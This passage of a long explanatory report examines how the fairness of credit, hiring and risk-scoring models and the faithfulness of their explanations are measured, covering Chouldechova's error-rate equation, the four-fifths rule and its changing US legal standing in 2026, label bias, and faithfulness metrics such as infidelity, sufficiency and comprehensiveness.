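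Better engineering would not remove this conflict unless it also removed the errors. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1 − *p*) people who would repay gives the false positive rate:

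FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 6.7%, for group B. Only the *p*/(1 − *p*) term differs. If two groups have different default rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives.

Chouldechova (2017) published this equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a paper on scores that predict reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions for a fair risk score. A score of 30% should mean a 30% risk in every group, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in every group, and so should people who do not have it. A score can meet all three conditions only if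 it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in every group.

The bank could make the false positive rates match by flagging fewer people in group A. To get that group's rate down to 6.7% with the same precision, the model would have to miss about 73% of group A's defaulters, while still missing only 20% of group B's. Alternatively, the bank could flag ten more reliable payers in group B, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 20% and cut its precision to 57%. Those ten people would lose loans they would have repaid, and nobody in group A would be better off.

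The conflict is much milder when the groups have similar default rates. With default rates of 10% and 12%, and the same precision and miss rate as before, the false positive rates would be 2.2% and 2.7%. An overseer who can tolerate a gap of half a percentage point would not have to choose between the tests. She should therefore ask for the groups' default rates before accepting a vendor's claim that a large gap was mathematically unavoidable.

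### Whether a dispute over formulas is a dispute over fairness

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, software used in the US justice system to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants rated as high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true because the journalists were comparing error rates and Northpointe was comparing precision.

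In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue that fairness is a contested construct and that the two sides in such disputes understand it differently, though they appear to disagree only about formulas. Someone who wants equal precision thinks a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, while someone who wants equal error rates thinks no group should suffer more from mistakes. More data could not settle which formula is better, because the two sides are trying to measure different things. Jacobs and Wallach would rather have them argue openly about values, since defendants and other affected people find it hard to join a debate conducted in mathematics.

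Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about individual fairness, the idea that similar people should be treated similarly. A system can satisfy a group formula and still treat one member of the group much worse than a near-identical applicant. To prevent this, somebody has to decide what makes two people similar. Two loan applicants with the same income may look alike to the bank until it learns that one of them supports three relatives. One proposed method assumes that an accurate measure of each person's "quality" already exists, and Jacobs and Wallach object that this hides most of the difficulty.

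They also doubt that formulas comparing groups can cover everything people mean by fairness. Many ideas of fairness depend on questions of justice, including whether the procedure was just and whether it makes up for past wrongs. For example, an applicant who had no chance to correct a mistake in her file has a complaint about fairness that approval rates won't show.

One reply is that a law or policy can fix a single meaning of fairness for a single use. People disagree about how much alcohol makes someone unfit to drive, but once a law sets a limit, the police can measure whether a driver is over it. A bank could likewise decide to judge the fairness of its personal loan model by comparing how often the model wrongly refuses reliable payers in each group. The score would then have a definite meaning even if philosophers never agreed about fairness.

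Jacobs and Wallach note that in some research traditions a construct must have one agreed meaning before anyone can measure it, while in others researchers only have to state which meaning they are using. They prefer the second approach, which they consider more practical. Their argument therefore counts only against fairness scores with no stated meaning.

Their argument also doesn't apply to every disagreement over formulas. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate a false positive rate from its ordinary records. Two analysts who both care most about wrongful refusals might still disagree about whether to estimate the missing outcomes or report approval rates instead. Their disagreement is about measurement, and better data could resolve it.

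### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 threshold on many dashboards comes from an attempt by US agencies to define fairness for one use, judging employment practices. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or passing a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The court held that such practices could break Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

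In 1978, four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the women's rate is 67% of the men's, so the agencies would expect the employer to justify the test it used.

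The agencies therefore meant the rule to pick out hiring practices that needed a closer look. A ratio below 0.80 did not prove discrimination, because the employer could still show that the test was related to the job. The agencies could also act on a ratio above 0.80 if the gap was significant both statistically and in practice. In a small company, sampling error alone could move the ratio across the 0.80 threshold.

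The Guidelines, the source of the most famous number in AI fairness, are mostly about how the employer must next validate the test. The documentation rules alone list 34 essential items for showing that a test predicts performance, 19 for showing that its content matches the job and 25 for showing that it measures a relevant characteristic, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

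Software developers adopted the 80% figure but left out most of the document it came from. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) turned the 80% rule into a formal definition that a program could check. AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit that IBM released in 2018, included the ratio, and its online demonstration treated values from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so the result doesn't depend on which group is in the numerator. Toolkits like this could spread the ratio to products in any industry.

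The imaginary bank uses the 0.80 threshold for something far from its original purpose. The Guidelines applied it to hiring and compared groups by race, sex and ethnicity, while the bank applies it to lending and compares applicants under 25 with older ones. An employer below the threshold had to produce evidence about its test, but a dashboard that turns from green to red at 0.80 need not lead to any investigation. These differences remove any reason to think that 0.80 is the right threshold for the bank, though they don't make 0.84 a wrong description of its approvals.

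### The rule's legal standing in late 2026

The US government spent much of 2026 withdrawing support for disparate impact, the legal theory behind the rule. An executive order of April 2025 had directed agencies to stop using the theory in their guidance, regulation and enforcement. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's Guidelines were unconstitutional.

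The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to avoid them. Its example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which used an objective exam for promotions. White firefighters did better than others, so the city could either keep the results and risk a lawsuit or throw them out because of the race of those who had passed. The Office also found the Guidelines' validation requirements far too burdensome, and concluded that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

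The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) had already made the opposite case in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025). It called the Guidelines a clear, research-supported framework for hiring on merit, and warned that scrapping them without a replacement would undermine merit. Both sides have a point about measurement. An employer can improve an impact ratio by adjusting results by group, without making its test better. But if nobody has to validate the test, nobody may notice if it has little to do with the job.

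The opinion did not abolish the rule. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The federal government has been removing the Guidelines agency by agency. Its personnel office deleted references to them from its hiring regulations in July, and OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the Labor Department's copy, effective 26 October.

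The EEOC's copy matters most for private employers. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected a final decision to rescind it in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC appears not to have finally rescinded its copy by early December, so the four-fifths rule probably still stands in it, though perhaps not for long.

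In lending, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred since 1977 to an "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

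The effect on a US lender depends on the product. Disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws recognise it too, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and some car finance. A bank with the same low ratio on its mortgages and its credit cards could therefore face a federal claim over the mortgages but no action from the bureau over the cards.

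These changes show that law can give a ratio a definite meaning and later change it. The ratio used to show an adverse effect, which the employer then had to justify. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, statistics matter only as one sign of likely intentional discrimination. A ratio summarizes unequal results well because it is calculated directly from them, but it measures intent much less well because many practices produce unequal results that nobody intended. This reading uses the same formula to measure something different, so evidence for the old interpretation does not support the new one.

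### What New York City requires employers to calculate

New York City wrote the impact ratio into a law specifically about automated tools. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

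If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each category, then divides it by the highest rate. The categories cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest category's rate to get the impact ratio. This ratio can miss a disparity in who gets interviews. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

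The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without violating it, though other laws might still apply. It also does not require employers to report error rates or provide evidence that the tool picks good workers. DCI Consulting reported in February 2026 that New York State had audited the city's enforcement and that the city had promised improvements. Stricter enforcement would produce more of these ratios, but a candidate reading them still could not tell whether the tool had wrongly rejected qualified people from her group.

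### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Error rates and precision would help answer that candidate's question, but they depend on a record of who was really qualified. Engineers call the recorded outcome the label. At a bank it might be "defaulted", and in a hospital "needed extra care". If the label is biased, a harmful system can score well on a fairness formula.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but its score predicted future medical costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs than white patients who were equally ill, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than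 white patients with the same score.

About 18% of the patients the software picked out were Black, and the researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the figure to 46.5%. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who treated costs as the truth would have found little wrong. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health, which the software had not been designed to predict. Jacobs and Wallach use the case to show why predicting a label accurately cannot establish that the label is right.

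An invented example shows how the formulas go wrong. In each of two groups of 100 people, 40 need extra care. In group B, half of those 40 have trouble getting to a doctor, so their costs are low and the records don't show them as needing care. A model reproduces the records perfectly, flagging 40 people in group A and 20 in group B.

| Quantity | Group A and group B, judged by the records | Group A and group B, judged by real need |
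|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 100% and 100% | 100% and 50% |
| False positive rate | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Precision | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Selection rate | 40% and 20% | 40% and 20% |

The model misses half of the people in group B who need help, yet when judged by the records it passes every test except equal selection rates. The only warning is the impact ratio of 0.50, which the auditor would probably dismiss because the records show half as much need in group B. A biased label can therefore mislead people about the impact ratio even though the formula doesn't use the label.

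False positive rates and precision are inaccurate when people are wrongly labelled as reoffenders. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and Jacobs and Wallach point out that this includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. Suppose the police wrongly arrest more people in one neighbourhood, and a model flags those people as high risk. Those flags would count as correct, so the model's precision would look too high and its false positive rate too low. The difference in arrest rates would also affect *p* in Chouldechova's equation, so some of the conflict between fairness tests might come from policing rather than differences in behaviour.

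Banks have a related problem, because they have no repayment record for people they refused. A bank could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would normally refuse, and see how many repay. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, but the risk officer would get a direct estimate of how often the model turns away reliable payers in each group. Without such a sample, a false positive rate on a lending dashboard depends on guesses about refused applicants, and the vendor should explain how it made them.

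The records of who belongs to which group can also be wrong. Race and gender are contested categories, and Jacobs and Wallach recommend using people's own descriptions of themselves where possible. Analysts who don't have these sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses. If their estimates are less accurate for some people than for others, the errors will distort every group comparison, including the simple impact ratio.

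### Defining unfairness for generative AI

The systems discussed so far make decisions that can be counted. A bank's chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans makes no such decisions, and there may be no single correct answer to compare its replies with. Teams often use a general-purpose benchmark instead, such as BBQ, which counts stereotyped answers to a fixed set of questions. The bank may learn very little from the result about how its chatbot treats borrowers.

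*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) proposes defining the unfairness before choosing a score. It draws on Fair Equality of Chances, a principle from political philosophy, and divides any claim of unfairness into three parts: the harm or benefit at stake; the morally arbitrary factors, which should make no difference to who gets it; and the morally decisive factors, which can justify different treatment.

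For the bank's chatbot, the benefit might be learning about the cheapest loan for which a customer qualifies. Income and loan amount would be decisive, while dialect and the ethnic associations of a name would be morally arbitrary. The bank could then write pairs of messages that give the same income and loan amount but differ in dialect, and count how often the chatbot mentions the cheapest loan for each dialect. If it did so in 90% of replies to standard English and 70% of replies to another dialect, the gap of 20 percentage points would clearly measure unequal access to that benefit. A benchmark of stereotypes might miss the gap, because a polite reply can still leave out the cheapest loan.

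This approach makes moral choices visible, but the bank still has to make them. Age, for example, might be arbitrary when a customer asks about a car loan but relevant when she asks about a mortgage that would run into her retirement. Truong and colleagues want researchers to examine such assumptions against the values of the people affected, and to develop definitions for particular fields. They also call for rigorous ways to check whether unfairness scores work in real settings. Until someone runs such a check on the chatbot, the 20-point gap is good evidence about the bank's test messages but weaker evidence about its customers, who may write quite differently.

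## Turning the quality of an explanation into a number

The bank can base a fairness score on something it can count, such as approvals, but it has no comparable starting point for scoring how faithful an explanation is. If it already had a correct and readable account of why its model refused someone, it would not need SHAP or LIME. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, call the lack of this "ground truth" a central issue in evaluating explanations.

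Researchers score an explanation by treating it as a prediction about the model. They change some of the inputs, run the model again, and compare the new output with what the explanation implied would happen. The resulting score is called faithfulness or, in some papers, fidelity.

### Three formulas

The model gave the earlier applicant a 40% chance of repaying, compared with 70% for a typical applicant. SHAP attributed 22.5 points of the shortfall to her loan length and 7.5 to her current account. If an evaluator gives her a typical loan length, the model's estimate rises 25 points to 65%. A typical current account alone raises it 10 points to 50%, and both changes together raise it 30 points to 70%. SHAP's figures were therefore 2.5 points too low for each single change and exactly right for the two combined.

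Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns such errors into a score:

Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

x is the applicant's data, and s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, here a 60% risk of not repaying. I is the change the evaluator makes to the data, and s(x − I) is the score afterwards. φ is the explanation's credits, so φ·I is the change in score that the explanation predicts, which here is the sum of the credits for the altered inputs. The square brackets hold the actual change in score. For the three changes above, the squared errors are 6.25, 6.25 and 0, so the infidelity, which is their average, is about 4.2. Lower is better, and 0 means that every prediction was right.

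DeYoung and colleagues proposed two other formulas in 2020 for explanations that only name the important inputs, without giving them amounts. If R is the set of named inputs, then:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how far the model's output falls when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept, so a low figure is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those inputs are removed, so a high figure is good. Suppose an explanation names only the loan length. Keeping her loan length and making her account typical lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, so sufficiency is 10 points. Making her loan length typical instead lowers it to 35%, so comprehensiveness is 25 points. An explanation that named only her account would score worse on both, with a sufficiency of 25 points and a comprehensiveness of 10.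 To score a SHAP explanation this way, an evaluator usually takes the few inputs with the most credit and ignores how much credit each received.

Some formulas are too easy to satisfy. A completeness check tests whether the credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the typical one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods like SHAP, point out that this check is trivial for any method that guarantees the sum. SHAP's credits of 22.5 and 7.5 add up to 30 by construction. Swapping the two credits would assign the larger one to the wrong input, but they would still add up to 30 and pass the check.

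### One explanation, opposite verdicts

In the loan example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness both favour the explanation that names loan length, but they can also contradict each other completely. For example, a simple model might give a score of 1 (approval) to anyone who has a guarantor or a steady job, and 0 (refusal) to everyone else. A stricter model might require both. Suppose that, in each case, the applicant has both and the explanation names only the guarantor.

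| The model approves applicants with | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| a guarantor OR a steady job | 1 − 1 = 0, perfect | 1 − 1 = 0, worst possible |
| a guarantor AND a steady job | 1 − 0 = 1, worst possible | 1 − 0 = 1, perfect |

This table contains no measurement error. Under the OR rule, the guarantor was enough to get her the loan, but she would have got it without one. Under the AND rule, she needed the guarantor, but the guarantor alone was not enough. Saying she got the loan "because of the guarantor" could mean either that the guarantor was enough or that she needed one. A customer who wonders whether she can release her guarantor needs an explanation that scores well on comprehensiveness, while an auditor who wants to see adequate grounds for the approval might accept one that scores well on sufficiency.

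An explanation that names both inputs scores perfectly on both formulas under either rule. When an explanation lists every input, keeping the listed inputs always preserves the output, and removing them leaves nothing. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of the same length.

Under the OR rule, the explanation that scores best on infidelity depends on which inputs the evaluator removes. If the evaluator removes only one input at a time, the output doesn't change, so the explanation with a perfect score gives neither input any credit. If the evaluator also tries removing both together, the output falls by 1, and the best-scoring explanation gives each input a third of the credit. SHAP, with an applicant who has neither as its reference, would give each input half the credit and would not score best in either case. Sarpong and Commey warn that each choice of changes makes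 infidelity a different metric. Adding a little random noise to the inputs also tests something different from removing them.

### Several hundred metrics

These are three of many such formulas. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed automatic metrics for explanations, leaving out any that need human participants. They last searched the databases in January 2025, went through 1,459 papers, and kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. Those papers contained more than 400 metrics. Many differed only in a setting or a dataset, so the team merged the metrics into 41 groups.

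Faithfulness is the main target of 18 groups and a partial target of three more. The others measure things like the length of an explanation, its stability and the time it takes to compute. The team found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good result, so a vendor who reports 0.78 usually has no accepted pass mark to compare it with. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that comparing the score with those of random explanations is still informative. If random explanations of the bank's model score 0.75, a score of 0.78 is unimpressive.

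The largest group, with 119 sources, compares explanations with an answer known in advance. Sometimes researchers build artificial data so that they know which inputs matter. Often people have marked the parts of an image or text that they think should matter, and a high score then shows that the explanation matches their expectations. If these people expect income to matter but the model relies on postcode, an accurate explanation will score lower.

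### Inputs the model never met

When a formula removes inputs, evaluators have to replace them with something, because most models cannot run with missing values. They use averages, zeros, random values or, in images, black patches. The result may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose an applicant is 67 and has worked for 45 years. If the evaluator replaces her age with the average, 41, the data describe someone who has worked four years longer than she has been alive. The model's output may change a lot, but perhaps only because this combination is impossible.

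One repair, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), is to delete the supposedly important inputs from all of the data and train a fresh model, so that inputs with gaps are no longer unlike its training data. If the explanations were good, the new model should be much less accurate than one trained after deleting inputs at random. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a full round of training for every point on the curve. Dembinsky and colleagues note that retraining can also change a model in uncontrolled ways. The bank's risk officer wants to know what the model in service did, but ROAR tests a replacement that may have learned to use other inputs.

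A later method, ROAD, returns to the original model and fills the gaps with estimated values. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), which reviews these fixes, explains that ROAD's developers had found another leak, because the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the answer. If an evaluator blacks out exactly the pixels that make up a cat, the hole is still shaped like a cat. Two further methods, F-Fidelity and GOAR, also try to keep unfamiliar inputs from distorting the score, so the problem is well known but evidently not solved.

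Filling gaps with plausible values can also hide what the model relies on. Given 45 years of work, a plausible age for the applicant is about 65, so the model's output will hardly change even if it relies heavily on age. Sarpong and Commey describe the same dilemma in calculating Shapley values. Replacing inputs independently shows how the model responds, but to combinations that no real case would have. Using only realistic combinations avoids this problem, but mixes the model's behavior with correlations in the data. The score therefore depends on which method the evaluator chooses.

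### What a faithfulness formula leaves to the evaluator

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) offer a way to choose among the many formulas and defend the choice. They first prove that the choice matters by constructing one model with four inputs, one case with a score of 20, and three explanations of it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two inputs that each explanation credits most.

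| Credit for the four inputs | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins on one formula, so an auditor who chooses the formula partly chooses the winner. Adding an input never lowers the example model's score, so the reversals do not depend on the model behaving strangely.

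Shanklin and colleagues then break a faithfulness formula into three parts, which they call its specification:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered versions of the case the evaluator tries and how much weight each one gets
- the assessment, meaning what sort of response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how the evaluator combines the results into one number

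They rebuild eight published formulas from these parts, and check that each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Formula | What the evaluator alters | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs, by amounts drawn from a chosen distribution | The predicted change is close to the real one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of inputs, all the same size | Sets with more credit cause bigger falls in the score | Correlation |
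| Comprehensiveness | The named inputs | The score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | The top-ranked inputs, a few more each time | The score falls early | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | The top-ranked inputs, by adding noise | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the named inputs | The score stays high | One comparison |
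| Insertion curve | A blurred image, by restoring the top-ranked parts | The score is high early | Average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | The lower-ranked inputs, by adding noise | The score hardly moves | Average |

Small differences in the table can matter in practice. Suppose the model refused an applicant even though her long record with the bank counted in her favour. Removing that record would raise her risk score. An explanation of the refusal that named the record would lose points on comprehensiveness, which rewards only falls in the score, but could gain points on the prediction gap for important features, which rewards changes in either direction. ROAR is not in the table because it changes the model, and the scheme covers only tests that don't.

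Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why the formulas disagree. First, people might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do with fairness. One person might insist that an explanation match the model's internal calculation, while another is satisfied if removing the inputs it names lowers the score. Second, people might agree on the general idea but fill in its details differently for different uses. Third, they might agree on the details too but have imperfect instruments, like two thermometers that differ by half a degree.

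They argue that differences in detail explain most of the disagreement among the eight formulas. All eight compare an explanation with the same thing, the model's outputs for the real case and the altered ones, so the disagreement doesn't come from different ideas of accuracy. Each formula defines a different quantity and can compute it exactly, so the scores are not noisy measurements of one quantity. On this view, faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation's claims about the model be correct. The requirement is incomplete because it is seldom clear what those claims are. "Guarantor", for example, could mean that the guarantor was sufficient, necessary, or more important than anything else.

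The table supports this argument less than it seems to. The scheme only admits formulas that compare a model's outputs, so naturally everything in it shares that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the internal calculation would favour tests that the scheme leaves out, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that their conclusion may not extend beyond feature attributions and lists of named inputs. The point about unclear claims does not depend on the table, though, and the OR and AND models support it. To improve the verdict on "guarantor", somebody has to say what the word was supposed to tell the reader, because more careful measurement would not settle that.

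### Explaining a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a case where the law addresses what an explanation is for. Since amendments passed in 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders who refuse an applicant to state the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The 2026 rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B did not change these duties.

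Congress expected the notices to reduce discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so they could improve their position or correct a mistake in their records.

Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a procedure in 2022 for choosing the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The software first groups related inputs into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as credit history. It then uses a version of Shapley values to calculate how much each factor contributes to the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice lists the factors that contribute most. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores best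 on a variant of faithfulness correlation, though nobody presented the procedure as using a faithfulness formula.

They argue that the setting gives good grounds for choosing a particular reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant, and she needs to know how she missed the standard, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just passed. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

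The choice of comparison customer can change which reason comes first in a refusal notice. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 for each year of credit history an applicant lacks and by 0.5 for each missed payment. A refused applicant has four years of history and two missed payments. Compared with a strong customer who has 20 years and no missed payments, her short history adds 1.6 to her score and her missed payments add 1.0, so the short history would come first. Compared with a borderline customer who has six years and no missed payments, the figures are 0.2 and 1.0, so the missed payments would come first. Both lists are arithmetically correct, but the second explains much better what kept her from getting a loan.

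Even here, the choice of reference is not quite settled. The other example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and the interpretation does not require any one method. The rules therefore only permit a borderline reference, although it better suits the purpose of the notice.

The setting does not determine how to treat factors that work together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilization (using most of her available credit) add 4 to her risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting her utilization alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either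 of the listed reasons. If the utilization figure was a clerical error, she would have no reason from the notice to check it.

This is the AND model again, and it suggests ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone, but the OR model shows that this rule fails too. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, then fixing one changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither factor any credit for a penalty they plainly caused. Dividing the credit is useful for explaining what produced the score, and testing single changes is useful for deciding what to fix. The law requires "principal reasons" but doesn't specify which method to use.

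Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and they leave the assessment and aggregation parts of the Wells Fargo procedure for future work. A cautious lender could run both rankings and have someone review the cases where they produce different notices. This would show how many applicants the open question affects, though not which notice was right.

### The case for not using the scores at all

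Other researchers think the existing scores are too unreliable for any of this to help. The best evidence comes from Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, who tested four metrics on decision trees, whose workings they could read. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about the brightness of single pixels. An explanation that lists the pixels on the path to the answer should be perfect, so a sound metric should give it a perfect score.

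The team used two collections of 52,000 small artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. In one, the shapes sat on a black background, so that blacking out a pixel often produced a fairly ordinary image. The other had textured backgrounds, where black pixels would look out of place. These are the average scores on 2,000 test images from each:

| Metric | Score the team expected | Black background | Textured background |
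|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a proposal for health applications, treats fidelity as the most important technical property of an explanation. But it excludes the current fidelity metrics because nobody has validated them, and allows better ones to be added later.

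The expected scores in the experiment were probably too strict. Even though the OR model is easy to understand, no pair of credits brings its infidelity to 0 if the evaluator removes the inputs both singly and together. Region perturbation, also called the area over the perturbation curve, is an average fall in the model's output, so its maximum depends on how far the output can fall. The explanations may also have been imperfect. The tree shows exactly which pixels it used, but the team took each pixel's credit from a training statistic, which may not match how much that pixel affects the tree's output for a particular image. A score of 0.22 could therefore come from a metric that is working properly.

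The drop between the two backgrounds is harder to dismiss. The team trained a separate tree on each collection, so the background was not the only difference. Still, in the conditions where removal creates stranger images, faithfulness correlation fell by more than half and infidelity became useless. Region perturbation did not fall, although the team describes all four metrics as doing much worse.

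Shanklin and colleagues reply that this paper answers a different question, because knowing how reliably a formula measures something does not show that it measures the right thing for a given use. That is true, but a lender could also have an excellent argument for using comprehensiveness and still get a worthless number because the model was reacting to impossible applicants. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which faithfulness scores shifted with the replacement values and the order of removal, and dashboards usually show neither setting. Whether different metrics agree in practice is a separate question that requires data on many explanations.

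The sceptics' case is strong against an all-purpose faithfulness score, but weaker against a score meant to support a specific claim and tested on models for which the evaluator knows the answer. Sarpong and Commey describe one such test for text models. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always goes with one label, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether the explanation ranks that word near the top. The bank could do the same with ethnicity. The result would hold only for the kind of shortcut the bank planted, but a risk officer would at least know what a good score meant. To interpret the dashboard's 0.78, she would have to ask the vendor which formula produced it, what replaced the removed inputs and what a random explanation would have scored.

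### Scoring a language model's written reasoning

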